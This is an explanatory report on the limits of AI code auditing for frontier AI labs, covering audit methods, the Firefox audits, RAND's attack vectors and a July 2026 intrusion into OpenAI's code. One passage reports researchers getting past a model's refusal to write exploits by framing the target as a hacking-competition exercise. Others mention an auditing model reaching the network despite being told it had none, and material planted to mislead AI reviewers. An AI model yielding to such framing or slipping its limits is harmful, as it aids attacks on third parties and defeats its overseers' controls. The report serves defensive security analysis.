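# What AI Code Auditing Leaves Open at a Frontier AI Developer

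## What a frontier AI developer must protect and how an AI code audit works

An AI code audit is a search for security flaws in which AI models read, run and test software and may propose fixes. Frontier developers, or labs, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Several sell tools for such audits and also run such audits on their own code. In 2026 the models began to find flaws faster than people could fix them. How much a lab gains from this depends on what an intruder would want from it and how much of its defenses consists of code the lab can read and change.

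### What the lab guards

A lab's most distinctive possession is its model weights, the file of learned numbers that is the trained model. Training takes months and a great deal of money, but anyone who copies the file gets the model without either. Training code and research findings are harder to lock away because researchers need constant access to them, and a rival who had them could skip much of the expensive trial and error. The lab also holds customer data, including conversations, uploaded documents, and the source code that businesses send to its models. It must also protect control of its systems, because someone who can start jobs on its computers or alter the model that customers receive can do serious harm without copying anything.

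Several layers separate these things from the outside world. A researcher logs in from a laptop through an identity provider, which checks who the user is and issues the logins that other systems accept. With single sign-on (SSO), that one login gives access to chat, documents and the repository where the lab keeps its source code. A build system turns the code, along with a lot of software from elsewhere, into running programs and sends them to the cloud accounts that hold data and weights. Training runs take place on the accelerator cluster, which has many thousands of specialised chips. Customers have a separate route in, through the public app and the interface for programmers.

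An attacker does not have to go through the layers in order, since someone with a stolen cloud login can skip the laptop. A route is one path from an attacker's first contact to the thing being protected. The attack surface is every point where someone could gain unauthorized access.

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program's design or code that lets someone break its security. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw, and a patch is a change that removes the flaw. A dependency is software written by others that the lab's own software needs in order to run. Firmware is software built into a hardware component, and the manufacturer usually supplies it without source code. A credential, such as a password or a digital key, proves identity to a system, so anyone who holds a valid one can get in without using a flaw.

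### The steps of an audit

Programs that search for flaws in code long predate language models. The best-known technique is fuzzing, which means feeding a program vast numbers of odd inputs to try to make it crash. Language models can also reason about code, and they suit this work because most flaws found each year are variants of known patterns, a finding reported by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that the Firefox engineers' early trials with models such as GPT-4 produced too many false reports to be worth scaling up. That changed when the models improved and engineers gave them a harness, software that lets a model write and run a test to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

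An audit starts with choosing which code to examine, and the auditor needs it in readable form, which in practice means the source. Mozilla uses both human judgement and automated signals to choose the files and functions its system examines. The agent in OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* goes through a whole repository once, including its history, and then inspects every new change. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2% of changes introduce a bug, so a single pass is soon out of date.

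The next step is to write a threat model, which describes what the system does, whom it trusts and what counts as a flaw. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), a guide drawn from work with security teams, describes one team with a false positive rate of 40%. The team's findings were reproducible, but the developers who owned the code dismissed them because the attacks did not fit the project's threat model. Another team found that 90% of findings were exploitable where the threat model was well defined. A security chief complained that the AI model had "good context of the code, but not good context of us." An AI model can draft the threat model from design notes and past flaws, but someone who knows the system has to correct it. Google Cloud warns that company documentation is often out of date, and that an agent may infer from an old diagram a protection that no longer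 exists.

Agents then search the code. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through many steps. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, first pointed a general coding agent at a repository and got poor coverage, partly because such an agent pursues one hypothesis at a time. Auditors therefore divide the code among agents. Mozilla gave each agent its own temporary virtual machine and one target file, and told it little more than "there is a bug here, find it and build a test case". Anthropic reports that long checklists make the search worse, and that teams that simply added agents got mostly duplicate findings. Because the models' output varies, another run over unchanged code tends to find something new. Auditors stop when further runs find too little to justify continuing, which is a judgement about risk and doesn't prove that the code is free of bugs.

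To reproduce a flaw, the auditing agent must be able to run the software in an environment isolated from everything else. One team told its model that it had no network access, but the model found that it could fetch files from GitHub. The agent builds a proof of concept, which is an input or script that triggers the flaw, and a second agent that has not seen the first one's reasoning tries to refute the finding. Across the teams Anthropic worked with, adding the second agent roughly halved the share of findings that nobody could exploit. Requiring the second agent to build a working proof as well brought false positives close to zero. The test copy must also match the software the company runs. In one scan, the agent reported a flaw only because it had downloaded an older version of a library than the one in use.

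A running copy of the software is very useful but not essential. Anthropic says several teams, including its own, have had good results from reading source code alone, though this required more checking afterwards.

Rating a flaw's severity means judging whether an attacker can reach the code, what conditions the attack needs, whether it requires a login, and who is harmed if it works. Models do this poorly and tend to rate flaws too high. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a set of 27 findings in which 14 had the wrong severity, 13 of them too high. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gave about 50 partners early use of the model Claude Mythos Preview, covers a larger sample. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical.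 They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. A team that starts at the top of the model's list will spend some of its time on flaws that are overrated or not real.

The fix needs an owner who understands the code and has the right to change it. A common mistake, which CSET calls patching the exploit, is to block one way of using the flaw but leave its cause in place. Testing must then confirm that the flaw no longer triggers and that the program still works. A model can write the patch and run both checks, though Anthropic advises maintainers to review the patch as strictly as any outsider's contribution.

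The last step is deployment, since a patch protects nobody until it is running. Ownership of the code makes the largest difference at this step. Anthropic counted more than 2,100 patched flaws in the first three weeks of its auditing product, and it credits the speed largely to customers fixing their own code. By contrast, of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic (2026) had reported to open-source maintainers by 2 November, 629 had a patch.

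### Firefox, the method at its best

Anthropic chose Firefox as a hard target because it is complex and experts had tested it for years. Its researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 look for known flaws in earlier versions. The model did well, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so the researchers then had it search the current version. Within twenty minutes, it reported a memory error in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. While people were still confirming and submitting that error, the model produced fifty more inputs that crashed the program. In two weeks it went through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Of these, 22 were security vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity, and Mozilla shipped the fixes in Firefox 148.

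Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system and switched it to Claude Mythos Preview after getting early access to the model. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, contained fixes for 271 flaws the model found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Some of the bugs found in the wider effort were 15 or 20 years old. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

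The figure of 271 counts individual defects. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla's advisory for the same release has 41 entries, because Mozilla grouped many bugs it found internally under one catalogue number. Mozilla has since begun to publish one advisory per bug. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, caution that such counts are not a reliable measure of security.

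A high-severity rating also does not show that a bug can be used to break in, because Mozilla infers the danger from the type of crash and generally does not build an exploit to check. A real attack on Firefox usually has to chain several flaws, because the browser confines each website to a sandbox, a process with few privileges. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the bugs it had found, the model succeeded in two cases after several hundred attempts, and only in a test environment without the sandbox. But in a later Anthropic test on 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced working exploits in 181 of 250 trials, according to Help Net Security.

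Mozilla's engineers saw in the harness logs that the models repeatedly tried to escape the browser's sandbox with a trick that outside researchers had used in earlier years. Every attempt failed because Mozilla had responded to those researchers' reports by changing the browser's design, not just fixing each bug.

Firefox suits this kind of audit unusually well. Mozilla holds the source, employs people who can write the fix, and ships the update to hundreds of millions of users. It already had tools for testing the running browser, and memory errors cause a crash, so an agent can confirm its findings. Even so, audits are still finding flaws, though Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argued that defenders can now win decisively (a zero-day is a flaw attacked before a fix for it exists). Firefox 159 arrived in October with 167 security patches, according to Arghire's *Chrome and Firefox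 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (2026). In November OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more unknown flaws, which Mozilla rated high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some of these may be in new code, but nine months of auditing with the best available models had still left many flaws for the next model to find.

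Publishing a fix also creates a risk, because an attacker can work out the flaw from the patch and use it against people who have not updated. The Russian security-news article *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla has seen signs that a weaker model, GLM 5.3, can do this with some of the flaws that stronger models found. Mozilla now releases updates weekly and keeps the tests that would reveal a flaw secret until the patch is out.

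### What labs report about their own code

A lab's position is much like Mozilla's for code that it wrote and runs on its own servers, with the advantage that it can update a server without waiting for millions of users to install the update. But the flaws are often different. For example, a missing permission check in an internal web service doesn't cause a crash, and an agent can recognise it only with information about who should have access.

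OpenAI has been the most specific about results. In October 2025 it said Aardvark had been running continuously across its internal codebases for several months. In March 2026, when it renamed the tool Codex Security, it described two of the internal finds. One let an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. The other was a critical login flaw that crossed the boundary between customers, so agents can evidently find permission errors as well as memory errors. OpenAI's security team patched these and many other issues within hours. The company also scans the open-source projects it relies on most. It gave no total for its own code. The 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings in the March announcement come from other organisations' repositories.

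Anthropic's May 2026 guide confirms that the company's own team scans source code, and Anthropic has committed to scanning every open-source package it adopts in future. Its published counts, like that commitment, concern other people's software. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* says that Google tested CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that finds and repairs flaws, across its own production environments.

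These statements show that the labs audit their own code and find serious flaws. They also announce products for sale, and an outsider cannot tell from the statements what share of a lab's code the agents have covered or how many flaws remain.

The lab's own code is one route in. The others are:

- flaws in open-source dependencies that the lab cannot fix itself
- malicious updates to trusted packages and build tools
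- closed firmware, accelerator drivers and hardware
- cloud, identity and software suppliers
- cloud misconfiguration and excess permissions
- people, by way of help desks, stolen credentials and insiders

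## How to tell whether a code audit can close a route into the lab

A code audit closes a route if the attacker needs a flaw in some piece of code, the auditor can find that flaw, and the lab gets a fix running in time. Each condition can fail on its own, so a security engineer who says that an audit "cannot reach" a route may mean that nobody can read the code, that the code is fine and the weakness is somewhere else, that someone else controls the code, or that the fix never reached the running system. Each of these problems has a different remedy, and four questions are enough to tell them apart.

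### Four questions to put to any route

The first question is whether there is code the auditor can read or run. If a lab buys network cards whose firmware arrives as an encrypted file, for example, its auditing agents have nothing to examine. The lab can instead make access to the source a condition of the contract, buy from another vendor, or arrange the network so that a hijacked card can reach very little. A partial audit is possible when the lab has a compiled program without its source, since an agent can still run and attack it.

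Even when a route involves code, a code audit can close it only if the weakness is in that code rather than in a setting, a login or a person. Suppose a lab's storage service checks permissions as designed, but an engineer preparing a demonstration opens one folder to the whole internet and forgets to close it. An agent could read every line of the service's code without finding a fault, so somebody has to check the settings instead. If the weakness is a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who sounds convincing, the lab has to change how the help desk verifies callers.

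It also matters whether the lab can change the code. Suppose an agent finds a serious flaw in an open-source database that a cloud supplier runs for the lab. The lab can read the source, but only the supplier can install a new version, so the flaw remains until the supplier does so. Meanwhile, the lab can press the supplier for a fix, switch off the affected feature or move its data. The lab would not have known to do any of this without the audit, but the audit alone does not close the route.

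The last question is whether the fix reaches the running system, and how soon. For example, a team might fix a login flaw on Monday and have the main servers running the new version by evening, while a second copy of the service, set up two years earlier for a business partner, keeps running the old version until spring. The auditors did their job, but the lab lacks a record of everything it runs and a way to update all of it.

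If the answer to any of the four questions is no, auditing alone won't close the route. Even if every answer is yes, auditing may still fail to close it, because audits miss flaws. Intrusions also usually have several steps, so analyzing a real case, such as the July 2026 intrusion at OpenAI, means answering the questions for each step. Fixing the code involved in a step the attacker can't do without stops the whole attack.

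### RAND's 38 attack vectors

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, and later work on lab security builds on this list. An attack vector here is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights, so it is usually one step of a route. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and looked for evidence that someone had used each method against a real system.

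RAND did not assess which vectors a code audit would stop, so the table shows the result of applying the four questions to each one, assuming an audit of everything in the lab's own repositories. "Closes" means the audit and the resulting fixes would remove the vector entirely. "Narrows" means they would remove some of the openings that the vector includes.

| RAND category | Vectors | Closes | Narrows | Leaves alone |
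|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
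| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **38** | **0** | **9** | **29** |

The column of zeros comes partly from RAND's categories, which group vectors by the attacker's method regardless of who wrote the code. "Finding and exploiting individual zero-days" therefore covers flaws in both the lab's customer interface and a researcher's phone. In one of RAND's examples, a spying operation used four zero-days against the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company, and auditing Kaspersky's own code would not have helped.

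A code audit doesn't change the other three vectors in the category on running unauthorized code. Two involve flaws that someone has already reported, where the lab's difficulty is installing the patch or waiting for a complete one. The third is a state's access to zero-days in bulk. RAND notes that Chinese law requires people to disclose zero-days to the state before they tell the company responsible. Such a stock is valuable because it contains flaws in widely used products, and a lab's private code is a small part of what the lab runs.

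A code audit helps protect credentials where developers have left passwords or keys in the code. RAND cites a count of 5.5 such secrets per 1,000 changes submitted on GitHub. An agent reading a repository can spot them, but someone then has to cancel the key, because deleting it from the code doesn't disable it. Social engineering, password guessing and using one stolen login to obtain others are largely problems outside the code.

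An audit can find flaws in the code and encryption that control access, but its value depends on how much of that code the lab wrote. RAND advises organisations with modest security budgets to use standard login products unmodified, because home-made ones are more likely to introduce flaws. A lab that takes this advice has little access-control code of its own to audit. It also remains exposed to deliberate backdoors in standards and products, and to the theft of other companies' secrets, such as the keys certificate authorities use to vouch for websites.

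Attackers can also bypass the main security system. Many companies keep their cloud settings as files in a repository, and an agent can check those files for misconfiguration. But it won't see a change that an engineer made by hand on the cloud provider's website. It can also examine neglected ways of logging in, such as password recovery, if the lab wrote the code for them. A spare copy of the weights that a researcher forgot to delete involves no faulty code.

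Prompt-triggered code execution, one of the AI-specific vectors, is the vector that a code audit comes nearest to closing. In this attack, someone words a request so that a model writes harmful code and the surrounding software runs it. RAND's example is MathGPT, an application that turned users' questions into Python programs, which an attacker used to access the application's private settings. The lab writes the software around its model and can confine whatever that software runs, even if people can still prompt the model to write harmful code. An audit also reduces the exposure from flaws in machine-learning software, much of which comes from outside the lab. It does nothing to stop deliberate tampering with that software before it reaches the lab, or model extraction and distillation, in which someone reconstructs the weights or imitates the model by querying it many times.

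Supply chain attacks have one entry in the "narrows" column, for outside code that the lab builds into its own programs and can therefore read. The lab's auditors have no access to the internals of purchased services and equipment, or to the systems of vendors that hold its data. An audit of the lab's code affects none of the 15 vectors in the remaining three categories, which include wiretaps, bribery and USB cables with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer. RAND found such cables on sale for $180.

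Several of these assignments are debatable. A strict reader would move misconfiguration, exposed credentials and outside code to "leaves alone", because each is fixed by something other than a change to the lab's code. An audit would then affect only six vectors. A generous reader would add password guessing, since a lab's login page may fail to limit attempts, and moving from one login to more powerful ones, since internal services may check permissions badly. That reader might also add side-channel attacks, because the timing of code can reveal a key, and model extraction, because an interface can return more detail than customers need. That would bring the total to thirteen, so an audit would still leave 25 of the 38 vectors alone.

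The count is a poor measure of risk because a military takeover of the data centre and social engineering each count as one vector. RAND also divided the running of unauthorized code into four vectors but put all outside code into one, and different divisions would have made auditing look better or worse. Its experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, but those scores estimate whether a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. Estimating how often attackers try each method requires breach statistics. The table is more useful as a list of gaps, because every vector in the last column needs an owner outside the code-audit team. RAND similarly notes that extra spending on one of its categories does not compensate for a gap in another.

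### Where auditing fits in the five security levels

RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the kind of attacker that a system at each level can probably stop. Each level has a benchmark, a list of the measures that experts would expect to find there. All five benchmarks include searching for flaws.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation, up to about | Search for flaws in the benchmark |
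|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Internal review at least once a year |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Outside reviews and rewards for reported flaws |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Elite outside team with access to design and code |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Staff who can discover zero-days, source-code audits for hardware |
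| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Active search for crucial unknown flaws |

Insiders are an exception to the resources in the SL3 row. They have much less money and skill, but they start with access.

These searches are a small part of each benchmark, and from SL3 upwards RAND assumes that they will fall short. A lab at that level has to expect attackers who hold zero-days or have studied a system for longer than its developers did. RAND therefore asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and it prioritizes removing exposed code over checking it. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". At SL4, so little should remain exposed that people can review all of it, often by hand. AI auditing probably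 changes this somewhat, because at the speed of the Firefox audit a lab can review a larger surface than RAND had in mind in 2024. But there is still reason to have several layers as long as audits keep missing flaws.

### What has changed since 2024

The framework's patching deadline also looks outdated for any software whose patches are public. The SL2 benchmark gives a lab 21 days to install security updates on production systems. RAND already knew of flaws in remote-access products that attackers exploited within days of a patch, and Mozilla's experience suggests that AI makes this easier. The danger is smaller for the lab's private code, because outsiders don't see the fix.

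The resource figures are probably out of date as well. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, warns that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources. This implies that an attacker with $10,000 may eventually do things that RAND expected only from a richer one.

RAND has since extended its list from weights to research know-how. A new training technique may fit into a few sentences, so an attacker can overhear it at a party or read it off a screen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new, including former employees and drawing information out of people in conversation. The three categories that cover people, physical access, and surveillance or other unusual access to data and networks hold 25 of the 44 vectors, compared with 15 of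 38 in the older list. Judged by the four questions, an audit would narrow about eight of the 44. One of these, which is new for auditors, is that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show researchers material they have no permission to see.

The 20 experts behind the newer list judged several vectors feasible even for amateurs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name exposed credentials, misconfigurations, former employees, social engineering and software supply chain compromises, and say that these succeed mainly through the defender's human and process failures. The panel is small and its ratings are judgements, but the overlap with the table is notable. An audit of the lab's code does not address some of these vectors, and its effect on the others is debatable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also rename the levels WSL for weights and ISL for insights, since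 a lab might reasonably aim for level 4 on one and level 2 on the other.

Most of the other new work concerns SL5, the highest security level, which RAND said in 2024 nobody could yet achieve. The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. One of its two leaders, Thiergart (2025), described it in the talk *Security* as a group of around 40 people who hoped to give US labs the option of SL5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* defines the goal as cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security, so code auditing applies to only part of it.

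The group published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and the target date is now 2028 or 2029. It proposes a network with no connection to the outside world. Systems that handle weights directly sit in "weight enclaves" on this network, and the hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so that the weights stay inside even if other protections fail. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code interactively there. AI models can run their own research experiments elsewhere on the network, in confined environments, without full human review of the code.

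In such a design, auditing helps decide what gets signed. The enclave contains as little software as possible, which makes a thorough audit realistic. But the draft warns that attackers may plant material in code to mislead an AI reviewer, and that the best available detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. An auditor may therefore be able to read the code and still reach the wrong verdict. The three main questions that Thiergart and colleagues leave open are about vetting staff, detecting malicious data and securing long-distance links between sites, not about finding flaws in the lab's own software.

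Both RAND lists concentrate on theft, but an intruder may prefer to alter a model. The draft standard also covers sabotage. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in models, calls on NIST, the US standards agency, to write voluntary security standards for frontier developers. Its proposals include tracking where training data came from and verifying that nobody has changed the weights.

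### How the exercise goes wrong

The four questions assume that the lab knows what software it has. A full software inventory first appears in RAND's benchmarks at SL3, so a lab could meet SL2 without one. Governments are trying to improve software bills of materials, which list what each program contains. it-daily's *New AI Security Requirements* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its international partners have published new minimum contents for these lists, replacing a version from 2021. The lists show which libraries are inside a product, but not how many copies of it are running or on whose machines. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores passwords, began with a flaw in media software, more than two years after a patch came out. The software was on an employee's personal computer, so an inventory of the company's own software would not have included it.

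A code audit can also miss public services that an organisation has forgotten. RAND describes how hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left the control panels of Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers, open to the internet without a password. An agent that searches from the outside, as an attacker would, is more likely to find such a panel than one that starts from the repository, where nothing would lead it there. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes continuous testing from the outside by people. Even very careful organisations misjudge what they have connected. An expert told RAND that classified networks with no intended link to the internet were accidentally connected to it about 300 times a year.

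The audited repository may also differ from what the lab has deployed. The build system may fetch a newer version of a library after the audit, or an engineer may repair a server directly during an outage and never copy the change back. Answers to the four questions that are correct for the repository may then be wrong for the software that is running. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes frequent comparison of live systems with an approved baseline, which it calls a "gold image", and SL4 adds a formal standard for recording how software was built. The signature check in a weight enclave is stricter, since unsigned code won't run. But if the lab didn't build the approved version from the source that its agents audited, every server can pass either check while running unaudited code.

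## How researchers reached OpenAI's internal code in July 2026

In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron started from an image upload on OpenAI's public help forum and reached the company's internal code repository in under 72 hours. They proved their access by opening a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues normally review before accepting. The change was harmless, and they reported their findings to OpenAI the same day. The repository contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", according to Wall Street Journal sources quoted by Deutscher (2026) in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*. The published reports describe access to code and staff accounts, but not to model weights.

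Most of the details come from the researchers themselves. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini published *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. Hacktron sells AI security testing, so it gains from a striking story. But OpenAI paid for part of the finding, and the forum software's maker published an advisory. In *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (2026), Cornelißen also checked the account against the public records of the flaw.

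### From an image to a pull request

The forum runs on Discourse, an open-source discussion program, and people can log in to it with their OpenAI accounts. The researchers, who had been looking for weaknesses at frontier developers for some months, suspected that anyone who controlled the forum could use this login to get into other OpenAI services. They had examined Discourse before and found it a hard target, so this time they looked at the software it depends on.

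On 23 July the researchers traced what happens to an uploaded image. Discourse normally checks images with a tool that cannot read HEIC, the default photo format on iPhones, so it passed HEIC files to ImageMagick, an image converter. ImageMagick decoded them with a library called libheif, which meant that a forum user's file went straight into that library.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the software package that Discourse distributes and asked it to inspect the installed copy of libheif. The model found that this copy lacked a fix libheif's developers had already made. The package was built on Debian, a version of Linux that keeps older releases of programs in use and relies on fixes being backported, or copied into them from newer versions. Nobody had backported this fix, so a specially made image could corrupt the program's memory and let an attacker run commands on the server.

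By 24 July, Opus 4.8 had written an exploit, but it worked only with a standard memory protection switched off. Discourse leaves the protection on, and Opus 4.8 couldn't reliably get past it in several more sessions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening. The researchers gave it the same problem, and within about three hours it had an exploit that worked on their own computer. It then adapted the exploit to the kind of server Discourse uses, and early the next morning the researchers had control of the forum.

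A separate weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on then let the researchers take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, including several employees. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and one employee had connected it to the company's private code on GitHub. The researchers told that employee's Codex to open the pull request and stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC on 25 July.

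Deutscher puts the intrusion in June, but also says that Opus 5 came out the day after the first exploit. Other accounts date that release to 24 July, so June is almost certainly a slip.

The flaw also has two severity scores. Cornelißen identifies it as CVE-2026-32882, which is scored 7.1 out of 10 in the public record. Discourse gave its own advisory an 8.8, 李 reports in *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*. The two scores may rate different things. The blogger claudenews (2026) notes in *Claude's scary part isn't the exploit — it's the speedup* that the library's record describes a program reading memory it should not, while Discourse's advisory describes an attacker running code on the forum.

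The date of the fix matters more because it determines how much warning anyone had. rootxharsh and colleagues write that libheif's developers changed the faulty code in 2025 but did not document the change as a security fix. Cornelißen counts the fix as public from 19 May 2026, when the flaw's record appeared, and gives libheif 1.22.0 as the first safe version. Both accounts are probably right. Before May, Debian's packagers had little reason to single out this change. When Hacktron looked about nine weeks after the record appeared, Debian was still shipping versions 1.19.7 and 1.19.8.

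### What the models did and what the people did

The models found the missing fix and wrote the exploit. The researchers chose OpenAI as the target, guessed that the forum login might lead to further access, noticed the unusual handling of HEIC files, found the sign-on weakness and decided how far to go. They wrote in their post that "skilled human guidance remained important".

Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, adds that the model refused to write exploits against live systems belonging to others. The researchers got around this by making the target look like an exercise from a hacking competition. The refusal evidently didn't delay them long, since they had access to the forum by the next morning.

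Opus 5 succeeded within hours at a task that Opus 4.8 had failed to complete over several sessions. This is a single case, and the earlier failures may have helped the researchers set up the new attempt. Still, the difference is large, and anyone could use Opus 5 on the day of its release.

新智元's Chinese-language article *离谱，OpenAI被Opus 5黑了！* (2026) puts the cost of model use for the OpenAI break-in at tens of dollars. A wider investigation of the same library, covering many companies, cost less than $3,000 in model use, according to Trent. For comparison, Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) describes a single exploit that took a week in April, $2,283 in model use and about 20 hours of human help. The comparison is rough because that exploit targeted an outdated copy of the Chrome browser inside another application.

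None of these figures includes the researchers' pay. *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, as saying that anyone could use such tools to break into a company like OpenAI for $200 a month. That overstates this case, since the three people involved were specialists who had already studied OpenAI's systems. The tools lowered the cost of the exploit, which used to require a different specialist and much more time.

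### Who could have broken the chain

The table applies the four questions to each link. The last column gives one measure that would have stopped this attack at that link.

| Link | Owner | Could an audit find the weakness? | Who could fix it? | What would have stopped the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libheif | Its open-source developers | Yes, in the older versions | The developers, who already had | Labelling the 2025 change as a security fix, so that others copied it |
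| Debian's libheif package | Debian | Yes, by examining the installed version | Debian, or anyone building their own copy | Backporting the fix |
| ImageMagick | Its open-source developers | No reported flaw in this link | Discourse, through the settings | Refusing HEIC files |
| Discourse | The company of the same name | Partly, if the auditor followed the image into outside code | Discourse | Decoding images in a sandbox |
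| OpenAI's forum | Discourse hosted it for OpenAI | Only with access to the hosted software | Discourse for the software, OpenAI for the login | A separate login for the forum |
| Single sign-on | OpenAI | Probably, if the weakness was in code | OpenAI | Making a forum login useless for other services |
| ChatGPT and Codex accounts | OpenAI and its employees | No reported flaw in this link | OpenAI | Keeping staff work in accounts that cannot log in to the forum |
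| GitHub connection | OpenAI, using GitHub's service | No reported flaw in this link | OpenAI | Asking the employee to approve each use of the code |

An audit of libheif's newest source code would not have found this flaw, because the developers had already removed it. Opus 4.8 found it because the researchers gave it the version that Discourse shipped. A check of Discourse's own dependency list would also have missed it because, as Cornelißen points out, libheif came in with ImageMagick and Debian and is not on that list. Once the flaw had a public record in May, an ordinary scan of everything installed in the package could have matched the version number to that record without AI.

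OpenAI could also have looked for the flaw. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lists evaluations of third-party software used in its operations among the ways it finds flaws. If its agents had examined the forum's software in June and found this one, OpenAI could have reported the problem, asked Discourse to refuse HEIC files, or disconnected the forum from its login service, though it could not have installed a new library on Discourse's servers. Given how quickly Discourse acted in July, a report would probably have been enough.

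Trent concludes that nobody in the chain "owned the decoder as a security boundary". That is a fair description of the arrangement as a whole, though a little hard on Debian and Discourse, which both maintain their software and both fixed the problem. The library's developers had no particular reason to know that the security of a frontier developer's staff logins depended on their code. Debian supplied the library as one package among thousands, Discourse received it indirectly, and OpenAI left the forum out of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. An AI model found the missing fix in one session, but nobody responsible for the forum is known to have asked a model to look.

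The sign-on weakness mattered more than the image flaw. rootxharsh and colleagues stress that taking over any service that accepted OpenAI logins would have given them the same access. Updating libheif would have blocked their attack on the forum, but they could have looked for another service to attack. Fixing the sign-on would have protected employees' accounts from anyone who broke into the forum, whatever flaw they used.

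This link belonged entirely to OpenAI, so an audit of the company's own code had its best chance of finding a flaw here. Whether it could have done so depends on what was wrong, which the published accounts do not explain. The researchers call it both an "identity flaw" and a "misconfiguration". If the mistake was in code, an audit might have caught it, since OpenAI's auditing agent had found a serious login flaw before. If it was a setting, reading the code would not have revealed it. In both cases, the auditor would have needed a threat model in which the forum itself was hostile. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI's audits had covered this part of the login system.

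In the last two steps, the software apparently did what its users had set it up to do. Codex could reach the repository because an employee had connected it, and it accepted instructions from whoever controlled the account. 李 notes that such an account may also be connected to Slack, email and stored documents, so an intruder would gain access to all of them. The article recommends managing AI agents' logins almost as strictly as administrators' logins.

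### How OpenAI and Discourse responded

The researchers sent their first report to OpenAI between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC on Saturday 25 July, before they entered an employee's account. In the afternoon they added evidence of that access and contacted friends at the company. OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the first report and about seven hours after testing stopped. That is very fast for a login system with so many users, and OpenAI could do it because it controlled both the code and the servers.

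Discourse received its own report the same day, replied on Sunday and had a fix ready on Monday. It also put image processing in a sandbox, so a future flaw in a decoder would give an attacker much less access. The advisory followed on Tuesday 28 July. Debian released its corrected package, which also fixed eleven other libheif flaws, on 8 August. Waiting for that package would have left Discourse's customers exposed for almost two more weeks.

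Discourse updated the forums it hosts. Organisations that run the software on their own servers have to rebuild their installation. Updating through the web interface may leave the old library in place, so some of them may wrongly believe they are safe.

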